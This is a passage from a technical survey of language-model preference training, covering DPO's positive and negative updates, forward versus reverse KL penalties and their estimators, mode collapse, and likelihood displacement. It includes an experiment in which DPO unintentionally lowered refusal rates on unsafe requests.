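However, Wang and colleagues then obtained better results than standard DPO with schedules that do something very similar to both ablations. Their controlled DPO minimises

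2(1 − λ) · positive half + 2λ · negative half

and raises λ from 0 to 1 during training. Standard DPO corresponds to λ = 1/2. The chosen schedule for Qwen3-1.7B used only the positive half for the first 100 steps, shifted gradually, and used only the negative half from step 200. Several other schedules gave Qwen3-1.7B win rates of 83.6% to 87.9%, compared with 72.1% for standard DPO. For Llama3-8B the range was 69.5% to 77.5%, compared with 67.1%.

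Leaving out the push-down at the start seems to worsen results at first, but it can improve them later if a strong push-down follows. The order matters, so a single ablation can't establish a fixed value for either half. The win rates were not adjusted for answer length, so part of the gain could come from longer answers if the judge favoured them.

The choice of rejected responses also matters. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write solutions that look sound but reach the wrong answer. They then used DPO to train models that had already had reinforcement learning to prefer their own correct solutions to these wrong ones. Five of the seven benchmarks were in maths, and the other two, ARC and GPQA, tested transfer to other subjects.

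This was the only approach that improved the average score of all three models over reinforcement learning alone. DPO with ordinary wrong answers has the same negative gradient but did not do so consistently. Di and colleagues also cite Tian and colleagues, who found that SFT on wrong reasoning improved results in other domains. Wrong solutions can evidently contain useful steps, so a benefit from including them in training need not come from lowering their probability.

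### Negative updates in PPO and GRPO

Wang and colleagues found a different pattern in reinforcement learning. Throughout PPO and GRPO training, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers while the negative half consistently moved it away, so that the two nearly cancelled. The team saw this with PPO on general instructions and with GRPO on function calls, simulated retail conversations and maths. They interpret the negative half as keeping alternative answers available, which would agree with the entropy measurements of Zhu and colleagues.

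The role of the negative updates seems to depend more on the objective and the type of feedback than on where the samples come from. When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on new pairs from the current model, the positive and negative updates swapped roles as in offline DPO, though this was a single run. Fresh samples therefore do not explain the difference from DPO. In on-policy distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's judgement of its own output, the negative updates moved the student towards its final answers at every checkpoint they tested.

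The opposition between the halves is also a little puzzling, because with right-or-wrong rewards and exact on-policy sampling, they should on average push in the same direction for each problem, for the reason given in the four-answer example. The sampling settings may be part of the explanation. The PPO runs never sampled the least likely tokens, and the GRPO run on maths used a low temperature, which favours likely tokens. Imitating such samples makes a model more confident whether they are good or bad, which would bring it closer to final answers made of its most likely tokens. Pushing the samples down would do the reverse. But the function-calling and retail runs showed the same pattern at a standard temperature, so the sampling settings cannot fully explain it.

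A geometric comparison in *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) seems to give the negative half a larger role. The paper splits GRPO updates to Qwen2.5-7B by the sign of each answer's advantage. For each layer, it compares the 128 strongest directions in each half's gradient with the strongest directions in the full gradient. The negative half was closer to the full gradient, with an average angle of 28.0° compared with 40.5° for the positive half. This was despite the negative gradient being smaller, at 92% of the full gradient's size compared with 122% for the positive gradient. The paper concludes that learning depends more on correcting errors than on reinforcing successes.

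The measurement does not fully support this conclusion. Angles between sets of directions ignore sign, so a gradient and its opposite would be 0° apart. If the two halves add up to the full gradient, their sizes of 122% and 92% imply that they partly cancel, as Wang and colleagues found. The larger half, here the positive one, must then be closer to the full gradient by the ordinary angle between vectors. The comparison also covers only gradients during training and does not test how either half affects performance on new problems.

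### What theory predicts for DPO on new prompts

*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, by Im and Li (2024), gives a mathematical account of how DPO training carries over to unseen prompts. In their simplest case, each response is one token and training changes only the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn each prompt x into a list of numbers g(x), called its embedding. The reward margin r is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the dispreferred one's.

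For a new prompt x̃, the margin grows at a rate proportional to

average over training pairs i of σ(−r_i) · s_i · [ g(x̃) · g(x_i) ]

Here s_i measures whether the preferences for the two prompts agree. It is 2 if both the preferred and the dispreferred tokens match, −2 if they are swapped, and 0 if all four tokens are different. If the embeddings are similar, a training pair therefore helps on a new prompt when the preferences agree and does harm when they are opposed. It has no effect if the embeddings are unrelated.

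Im and Li use this formula to prove a bound on errors. They assume that the prompts form K pairs of clusters, one pair for each concept, such as a personality trait, with Q training examples in each cluster. The clusters must be narrow, and prompts about different concepts must not interfere too much. After a suitable, limited amount of training, the share of new prompts from the same distribution with a margin of zero or less is, with high probability, at most

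2 · K · Q² · exp(−Q^(1/4) / 6)

This simplified version of the bound is extremely loose. Even with a single concept, it falls below 100% only when each cluster has more than five billion examples. A positive margin is also a weak form of success, because the model may still prefer the wrong response, just less strongly than before.

The qualitative predictions hold up better. Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B to answer yes or no to statements about its personality and views, on one to 16 traits at a time. As predicted, margins on both training and test statements grew more slowly when there were more traits to learn. They updated all of the model's parameters, so the pattern extends beyond the last-layer case.

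Wang and colleagues cite this theory to suggest that negative updates may help DPO generalise beyond its training distribution. But the guarantee covers only new prompts from the training distribution, and Im and Li do not compare DPO with positive-only training. Pushing down the rejected response would hardly matter in their yes-or-no setting, because raising the probability of "yes" lowers that of "no" by the same amount. Each training example therefore moves the last layer in the same direction under either method. A theoretical case for negative updates would need to cover many possible responses, including bad ones that become more likely when training makes good ones more likely. Im and Li derive the equations for longer responses but do not prove a guarantee for them.

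## Does reversing the KL penalty change the result?

RWR and DPO share an ideal policy derived from a reverse-KL penalty, β · KL(π || π_ref). Switching to a forward-KL penalty, β · KL(π_ref || π), changes that policy, regardless of which loss is used to fit the model to it. The algebra and the experiments only partly support many researchers' expectation that the forward penalty will preserve variety, which is based on forward KL's reputation for covering every mode.

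### The ideal policy under a forward-KL penalty

The objective becomes

J_fwd(π) = average over y from π of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_ref || π)

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise J_fwd. The marginal gain must therefore be the same number λ for every response:

r(x, y) + β · π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x) = λ

Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

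λ has to exceed the highest reward, because otherwise some probabilities would be negative. As λ rises from that point, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value makes them sum to one. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove this for a reference model that gives every response some probability. λ has no simple formula, but a computer finds it quickly.

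In the running example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.25, λ is about 1.018. The table compares the two ideal policies at three strengths of penalty:

| β | Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reverse KL | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 5 | Forward KL | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | Reverse KL | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | Forward KL | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
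| 0.05 | Reverse KL | below 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| 0.05 | Forward KL | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.940 |

When the penalty is heavy, its direction makes almost no difference. At β = 0.25, the forward penalty keeps more probability on A, the most common response, than the reverse penalty does, but it also puts more on C, the best response. Its policy is less varied overall, with an entropy of 0.80 against 0.98 for the reverse penalty. Below about β = 0.15, the forward penalty instead leaves more probability outside C. Whether the forward penalty gives a more diverse policy therefore depends on β.

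The two marginal conditions explain the pattern. Under reverse KL, the rate at which the penalty rises as a response becomes more likely grows with log(π/π_ref) and has no upper limit. Under forward KL, making a response more likely instead lowers the penalty, at a rate of π_ref/π. This rate shrinks towards zero as a response becomes more common than it was under the reference, so further increases in C's probability have little direct effect on the penalty. The rate grows very fast as a response's probability approaches zero, which keeps A's probability above zero.

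The answers that remain likely under the forward penalty are also not especially good. A has the lowest reward, but it remains more likely than B at both of the smaller values of β because the reference model favoured it. A user who wants several good answers would not want this kind of variety.

### The same rule for other penalties

Both penalties belong to a family called f-divergences. Write u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference model's samples. Reverse KL has f(u) = u · log u, and forward KL has f(u) = −log u. If every response keeps some probability, the best policy satisfies

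r(x, y) − β · f′(u) = the same constant for every response

The multiplier u therefore depends only on the reward. Two responses with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities are the same as under the reference model, whichever member of the family is used as the penalty. If one correct solution is fifteen times as common as another before training, it remains so in the ideal policy, at any β.

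The rule also gives forward-penalty versions of the two methods in this comparison. For RWR, the weight exp(r/β) becomes β/(λ − r). For DPO, solving the optimum for the reward gives r = λ − β · π_ref/π. λ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within a pair, as log Z(x) did before:

forward-penalty DPO loss = −average of log σ( β · [ π_ref(y⁻|x)/π(y⁻|x) − π_ref(y⁺|x)/π(y⁺|x) ] )

With the KL penalty reversed, RWR still makes positive-only updates and DPO still has a negative gradient, so the direction of the penalty and the sign of the updates can vary independently. The first DPO step is also unchanged. Later steps behave very differently on long responses, because the loss no longer takes the logarithm of the probability ratios. If each of 200 tokens in the preferred response becomes 5% more likely, its ratio π_ref/π falls to about 1/17,000, and the push on that response shrinks by the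 same factor.

Statistical theory gives little reason to prefer one direction. Zhao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can come within ε of the best value of J_fwd with a number of samples from the reference model that grows as about 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier analysis of the forward penalty required growth of 1/ε², so ten times the precision now takes roughly ten times the data instead of a hundred. Earlier work had established the same 1/ε rate for reverse KL. With a weak penalty, the rate goes back to 1/ε² for both directions. Success in each result is defined by that direction's own penalised objective, so the results can't show which ideal policy users would prefer.

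### Responses the reference model never gives

The two directions differ most when the fine-tuned model gives some probability to answers that have zero probability under the reference model. Reverse KL then becomes infinite while forward KL stays finite, as in the earlier two-answer example.

Suppose the example has a fourth response, D, with a reference probability of zero and a reward of 1.5. The ideal policy under reverse KL never gives D. Under forward KL with β = 0.25, λ equals 1.5. The formula then assigns A, B and C a total probability of 0.20, and D gets the remaining 0.80.

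*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) treats this freedom as an advantage. Its method, RAPO, uses a forward-KL penalty so that training can reach high-reward solutions that the reference model rarely or never produces. RAPO also reweights the reference model by reward, so the reference already favours better responses.

The same freedom is dangerous if the reward is wrong about D. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates the risk with a bell curve as the reference and a model that moves 5% of its output to a new peak six standard deviations away. The model's main peak also drifts by 0.3, which alone gives a KL of 0.043 in both directions. Reverse KL is a far more sensitive warning that the model has invented some behaviour, since adding the new peak raises it to 0.745 but raises the forward KL only to 0.094. Moving the new peak further out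 hardly changes the forward KL, while the reverse KL grows with the square of the distance.

### Which gradient does the estimator follow?

The K3 estimator in GRPO reports a reverse KL while training follows the gradient of the forward KL, as explained earlier. Two other estimators, K1 and K2, are also common. With v again standing for a sampled token's reference probability divided by its current one, Zhang and Ba list what each estimator measures and what happens when a developer puts it in the loss and differentiates it:

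| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log v | Reverse KL | Zero |
| K2 | (log v)²/2 | Not the KL | Reverse KL |
| K3 | −log v + v − 1 | Reverse KL | Forward KL |

K1 is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but differentiating it as a loss term adds only noise and no regularisation, because its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the model's own samples. K2 gives the correct gradient on average, although it is a biased estimate of the divergence itself.

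Let v be a sampled token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the model. The reverse-KL gradient pushes the token down with strength −log v, and the forward-KL (K3) gradient with strength 1 − v. If the model has made a token 1,000 times more likely than it was under the reference, the strengths are 6.9 and 0.999. The K3 gradient can never push a token down with a strength above 1, however far the model has moved from the reference. For a token that has become ten times rarer, both gradients push upwards, with strengths of 2.3 and 9.

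K3 should therefore be good at restoring the probability of responses that the model is becoming less likely to produce, but only if the model samples them. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001, the upward push has a strength of 499 but occurs about once in 1,000 samples, so a typical batch may not contain one.

Zhang and Ba fix the estimators by multiplying them by a ratio that always equals 1 but whose derivative accounts for changes in which tokens the model samples. They also propose computing the KL exactly over the k most likely tokens and sampling only from the rest. For forward KL, they use the k tokens with the highest probability under the *anchor*, so the calculation includes tokens the model has stopped producing.

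Where the penalty enters the algorithm also matters. K1 works properly if a developer subtracts it from the reward as a plain number, because the policy gradient then multiplies it by ∇log π. When this is done for whole responses, the penalty on each token includes its own divergence and that of every later token. A penalty applied separately to each token in the loss omits the divergence of later tokens.

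Researchers disagree about whether including those later penalties helps. Zhang and Ba recommend leaving them out for reasoning models, whose responses are long and whose rewards are reliable. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) restore them in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They note that GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so a penalty included in the reward distorts the comparison between right and wrong answers. In their runs, including it before the rescaling made training collapse with all three models. Their method, FRPO, rescales the rewards, then subtracts the later penalties token by token.

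With Qwen3-30B-A3B, FRPO beat GRPO with a KL penalty in the loss on all six maths benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, FRPO was behind on four of the six, though two of those gaps were tiny. So neither recommendation seems to hold for every model. The comparison may also have changed the KL direction by accident, if the penalty in the loss used K3, as GRPO usually does.

All these results assume that the samples come from the current model. When they come from an older version, each KL variant needs its own correction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study these corrections in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. They observe that the choices of direction, estimator and correction are often hard to separate in published methods. This makes many comparisons of "forward" and "reverse" KL hard to interpret.

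### Experiments that reverse the penalty

In one of the more direct comparisons, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths with FRPO and changed the direction of the KL penalty, which they anchored to a frozen reference model. Their training curves were better with reverse KL, whether they used the K1 or K3 estimator. They suggest that forward KL kept the model's output more random than is useful for maths.

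Their final scores with K3 are less uniform. The table gives pass@16 as a percentage. The last two columns are from runs that subtracted an estimate of the average future penalty, which should have made the updates less one-sided.

| Benchmark | Forward | Reverse | Forward, average subtracted | Reverse, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6 | 84.8 | 75.2 | 68.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3 | 32.2 | 20.7 | 20.6 |
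| AIME 2025 | 18.9 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 19.9 |
| AMC23 | 70.6 | 79.2 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 58.6 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| MinervaMath | 46.4 | 48.0 | 46.9 | 47.8 |

Without subtracting the average, reverse KL led on five of the six benchmarks. With the subtraction, it led on four, and it fell behind on MATH500 but moved ahead on AIME 2025. The subtraction lowered the reverse-KL score on MATH500 by 16.6 points, more than the original gap between the two directions. Reverse KL probably suited this set-up better, but the evidence is too weak to show by how much.

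By contrast, forward KL did slightly better in a comparison on open-ended requests. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on WildChat conversations with each direction of KL penalty to the reference distribution, using a reward modified to preserve variety. On a separate test set scored by a different reward model, forward KL got 1.60 and reverse KL 1.45. Forward KL also produced more distinct kinds of answer, with an average of 4.62 against 4.14. Given the reported uncertainties, these differences are only about 1 and 1.4 standard errors. But forward KL led on all three measures of diversity as well as on the test reward, so the direction of the result is at least consistent.

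The type of task might explain the disagreement, since extra randomness does more harm in maths than in conversation. Differences in the anchor distribution might explain other disagreements. RAPO's forward penalty pulls the model towards a distribution that already favours high rewards, which is very different from requiring it to cover everything an untrained model might write.

He and colleagues provide evidence that the anchor matters in its own right. Ordinary PPO uses a reverse-KL penalty to stay close to the starting model π₀ and clips each update to stay close to the current model π_t. He and colleagues interpret the clipping as a limit on KL(π_t || π), which is a forward KL in the terms used here. Their variant, Dual-PPO, removes the clipping and adds a second reverse-KL penalty, anchored to π_t. (They call these penalties "forward", so their labels are the opposite of the usual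 ones.) The two penalties are equivalent to one, with an anchor proportional to

π₀(y|x)^α · π_t(y|x)^(1−α)

where α sets the balance between the old model and the current one. On requests for help, Dual-PPO's answers beat those of ordinary PPO 58.5% of the time. This may look like a win for reverse KL over forward KL. But a version that kept the clipping as well did slightly better, at 60.4%, so the moving anchor is a more likely cause than the change of direction.

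Zhang and Ba also made the anchor a running average of the model's past parameters. Combined with their new KL estimator, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search engine rose from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA. Because they changed the anchor and the estimator together, these gains cannot be attributed to either alone.

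The direction of the KL penalty matters less for the best response when the anchor moves. Suppose the model in the three-response example reaches its ideal policy at β = 0.25, and that policy becomes the new anchor. A second round under forward KL then raises the probability of C to 0.92, close to the 0.91 found earlier for reverse KL. Forward KL still leaves A with a higher probability, 0.036 compared with 0.004 under reverse KL.

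### The dispute over collapse

Reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate but less varied. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to reverse KL being mode-seeking. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual objective is maximised by a concentrated policy, so a model that collapses may have optimised it correctly. They show that the optimal policy can favour one response or several under either KL direction, depending on the penalty weight β, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

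In one of their examples, the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, reverse KL makes the better response exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other. If these are the only two responses, forward KL gives a ratio of about 200 to 1. That ratio is far smaller, but the better response still gets 99.5% of the probability.

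GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that following the gradient of J_fwd is not the same as fitting the model to any fixed target by forward KL. The gradient has two parts:

average over y from π of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) + β · average over y from π_ref of ∇log π(y|x)

The first part is an ordinary policy gradient that averages over the current model's samples, and it does not encourage coverage. The second part is SFT on the reference model's own responses. Forward KL is known for mode-covering when it is used to fit a model, as in RWR, but this does not carry over to a forward-KL penalty.

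*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that a reverse-KL penalty prevents collapse. It shows that the ideal policy gives every response a probability above zero if the reference does. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same algebra but mean something different by "collapse". At β = 0.05 in the three-response example, response A keeps a probability of about 3 in 100 million, which is above zero but would make no difference to a user.

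Even if an objective permits collapse, it does not fully explain why collapse happens. In their simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing a single answer, mostly "1", which the starting model already preferred. The ideal policy would have kept the starting model's ratio of "1" to "2", so the runs that settled on "2" cannot have been following it. The most likely cause is sampling noise, as in Zhu and colleagues' positive-only runs.

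### Changing the target instead of the penalty

If the ideal policy is too concentrated, one remedy is to choose a better one and fit the model to that. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by changing the rewards. They pick a threshold for a good response and take as z the good response that the reference model considers most likely. Every good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + β · [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

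With a reverse-KL penalty, modifying the reward in this way makes all good responses equally likely in the ideal policy. If the threshold is 0.5 in the three-response example, z is B, C's reward changes from 1 to 0.90, and the ideal policy becomes 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. The drawback is that C no longer gets any credit for being better than B. In the test with "1" and "2", many runs with the modified reward produced both answers about equally often.

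*Beyond Mode Collapse* regards a forward-KL fit to the target as ideal, but such a fit needs samples from the target. Its method, DMPO, therefore works within each group of sampled responses. It turns their rewards into target probabilities, rescales the model's own probabilities to sum to one within the group, and reduces the squared difference between the two. DMPO uses squared error instead of forward KL for numerical stability. This method can stop one sampled response from crowding out another, but it cannot restore a kind of response that no longer appears in any sample.

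*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term and describes the KL penalty as only an opposing force that needs careful tuning. Its method divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more. If that probability is held fixed when taking the gradient, the average update is the sum of r · ∇log π over outcomes. This is a forward-KL fit to a distribution proportional to the reward, the same fit that RWR with identity weights would make if the reference gave every outcome the same probability.

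Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have largely overlooked alternatives to reverse KL as a way to stop pass@k from falling while pass@1 improves. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that Li, Zhou and colleagues found more varied solutions were preserved by forward KL and by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded compromise between the two KL directions.

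Huang and colleagues' own proof, from October 2026, sets a limit on this remedy. They group responses into "strategies", meaning sets of solutions that training steps tend to push up or down together. Early in training, they treat each strategy as having a fixed effective reward. Let ν be the reference probability of the best strategy and Δ the gap between its reward and that of the runner-up. Under a forward-KL penalty, every other strategy has λ − r of at least Δ, so the optimum formula gives

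total probability of all other strategies ≤ β · (1 − ν) / Δ

A small enough β therefore makes the ideal policy arbitrarily close to a single strategy. Similar results hold for reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The proof shows that forward KL can fail to preserve variety, but its bounds also show that this happens at a much lower β than with reverse KL. Suppose the best strategy has a reference probability of 5% and a reward advantage of 1. Reverse KL guarantees it 99% of the probability once β falls to about 0.13, while forward KL does so once β falls to about 0.01. At β = 0.001, both penalties leave less than 0.1% for everything else. The proof is therefore compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, because forward KL can preserve more variety at moderate values of β and still lose it at the very low values that developers often use.

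The bound is also uninformative when two strategies are equally good, because Δ is then zero. Both penalties would keep such strategies in their reference proportions. Huang and colleagues reply that effective rewards are unlikely to be exactly equal in practice. This is reasonable, but the bound is still weak unless the gap is large compared with β.

In their language-model experiments, GRPO eventually collapsed on AIME 2026 problems whether it had no penalty, a KL penalty or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. They did not report separate runs for the two directions of KL. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with several solution methods for each problem and adds another penalty:

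KL(uniform distribution over strategies || softmax of the strategies' gains)

A strategy's gain is how much the average log-likelihood of its correct solutions has risen since training began. A softmax turns these gains into shares that sum to one. The penalty is zero when all strategies have gained equally, so it slows the strategy that has gained most and helps those that have gained less.

With Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for GRPO with or without the KL penalty and 40.0% for GRPO with the Jensen–Shannon penalty. Adding Mesh Learning's prompts to GRPO without the new penalty left the score at 43.3%, so the prompts alone do not explain the improvement. The new penalty is also a forward KL, but it pulls the model towards an even balance between strategies instead of towards the reference model's distribution over responses.

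## When does pushing down do harm?

A negative gradient makes a response less likely without specifying what should replace it. In many DPO runs, this also makes the preferred response less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. The effect can be harmless, but in one experiment it made models comply with dangerous requests more often after training meant to make them refuse.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

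DPO's loss doesn't change when the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses shift by the same amount, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. After SFT, both responses are far more likely than meaningless text, so training on other examples can lower their likelihoods a long way. Once the gap between them is wide, the pair's weight in the gradient is close to zero and almost nothing pushes the preferred response's likelihood back up.

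Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the small number of responses in a dataset. They show that, averaged over all possible pairs, the DPO loss has the same gradient as

−β · average of s(y) · log π(y|x) + ½ · average over pairs of KL(fair coin || coin with probability σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)))

Here s(y) is the chance that y beats a random response, minus ½. The first part raises the implicit rewards of good responses and lowers those of bad ones. The second part does not depend on the preferences and pulls all the implicit rewards together. If the average covers every possible response, the second part is zero only when the model equals the reference. A dataset has only a few responses per prompt, so in practice this part limits the differences between those responses' implicit rewards but not their common level.

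This explains why both likelihoods can fall, but it doesn't explain why they usually do, or where the probability goes.

### The squeezing effect

Suppose a model has one adjustable score per response and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A gradient step of size 1 against the log-likelihood of C changes their scores by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The table compares this with the same kind of step against A:

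| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After pushing down C | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down A | 0.882 | 0.107 | 0.011 |

Pushing down C lowers its probability by less than 0.01, because that probability was already so low. B loses about 0.047, more than half of its probability, although nobody marked it as bad. A gains everything that B and C lose. Two more steps against C would reduce B's probability to 0.018 and then to 0.007.

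Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. In this simple model, a small step against a response with probability p_k changes the log-probability of any other response j by about

η · (p_j + p_k − S), where S is the sum of all the squared probabilities

A bystander loses probability if p_j is below S − p_k, and S is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of one response. This explains why, as Ren and Sutherland describe, squeezing is worse when the model is already confident and when the pushed-down response is unlikely. When the step is against A, S − p_k is negative and every other response gains.

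The example leaves out that DPO also raises the preferred response. If B is preferred to C and the same step raises B as well, A's score doesn't change and B's probability rises to 0.21. A DPO pair therefore doesn't cause squeezing in this simple model, but it does when responses are long. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so once two responses have diverged, DPO lowers the dispreferred response's tokens at positions where it raises no alternative. The calculation for C then applies at each of those positions, and shared parameters spread the effect to other text.

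Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the likelihoods of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings of the preferred and dispreferred responses. None of the tracked responses became more likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they looked at the model's most likely token at each position along the preferred response. The average log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). SFT had raised the log-likelihood of the preferred responses more slowly, from −130 to −90.

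The most likely tokens may not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing confidence could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already differ clearly from what the model would generate. It attributes the problem to unregulated pushes on such answers rather than to preference training as such.

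Wang and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on the theory, because it describes a single update, while the positive and negative halves of DPO interact over a whole run. Their best schedules ended with only the negative half and still improved win rates, which suggests that late push-downs are not always harmful.

### Similar pairs and lost refusals

A second mechanism can do harm even when the dispreferred response is fairly likely. Suppose a model's scores for "No", "Never" and "Yes" depend on one adjustable number h, with multipliers of −1, −2 and +1. Their probabilities start at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the training pair prefers "No" to "Never". Raising h makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", so DPO raises h. If h rises by 1, "Never" falls to 0.02, but "No" also falls, to 0.51, and "Yes" rises to 0.47. Because training can change only h, it can lower "Never" relative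 to "No" only by making the model less negative overall, which favours "Yes".

More generally, write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, as before. One small DPO step changes the log-likelihood of the preferred response in proportion to

‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

The preferred response loses probability when g⁺ · g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². This is more likely when the model already assigns the preferred response high probability, since g⁺ is then small. This may partly explain Ren and Sutherland's observation that longer SFT before DPO makes the fall worse.

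Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced the effect in about the simplest setting possible. They asked OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B whether they agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. These are the average probabilities of the preferred answer before training and at its lowest point:

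| Model | Preference | Before | Lowest | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |

The first case is harmless, because the model still agrees with the statement. In the other two, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. Likelihoods fell even with a single prompt and one-token answers, so limited model capacity, long responses and large datasets, which earlier researchers had blamed, are not necessary causes.

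For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the network's internal vectors over the positions of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same for the dispreferred one:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

This has the same form as the gradient condition, with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen at five levels of the score. The sets ranked in exactly the same order by score and by displacement, and the preferred responses became more likely in the low-scoring sets. The word-by-word difference between the two texts did not predict displacement.

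The refusal experiment used unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these requests, each generated two responses per request. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another.

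DPO on these pairs cut Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out requests. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these drops. Training only on pairs of two refusals caused the drop, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers. In both kinds of pair, the difference between the responses had little to do with refusing.

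The harm therefore spread to new prompts just as a benefit would. A negative gradient can generalise well or badly, depending on which difference between the two responses the model learns.

### Why negative updates can also preserve variety

Squeezing concentrates probability on a model's most likely output, yet Zhu and colleagues found that negative-only training kept answers varied. The table of A, B and C shows how both can happen. Pushing down an unlikely response also lowers the probability of the other alternatives, while pushing down the most likely response raises the probability of all the alternatives.

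Zhu and colleagues trained on fresh samples, and a model mostly samples responses it considers likely. It would produce A ninety times for every C. If training pushed down every sample equally, the effects on the scores would cancel on average. When it pushes down only the bad ones, the average step goes against

sum over bad y of π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = ∇(total probability of the bad responses)

because π · ∇log π is the gradient of π itself. Sampling on-policy is therefore like using a loss on probability in place of log-probability. A fixed dataset with a loss on probability would have much the same protection, since the push on each response would shrink with π. For C, it would be 100 times weaker than in the example.

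Offline DPO has neither protection. How often each response appears depends on the dataset, however unlikely the response is under the model. DPO's own weight doesn't help much, because it depends on how probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, not on the probabilities themselves. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the model would almost never generate the dispreferred response. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.05 only after the likelihood ratio of the preferred to the dispreferred response has grown by a factor of about six trillion.

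*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when training repeatedly reuses the same negative samples. A positive update weakens as its response becomes likely, but a negative update pushes down the response's score with strength 1 − π, where π is the response's probability. This strength approaches 1 as the response becomes unlikely, so the score keeps falling at a steady rate and the probability falls exponentially.

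With a bell curve over continuous actions, as in robotics, the push grows with distance. Let m⁺ and m⁻ be the averages of the good and bad actions, and ρ the total weight on bad actions divided by the total weight on good ones. If ρ is below 1, the centre of the policy settles at

m⁺ + ρ/(1 − ρ) · (m⁺ − m⁻)

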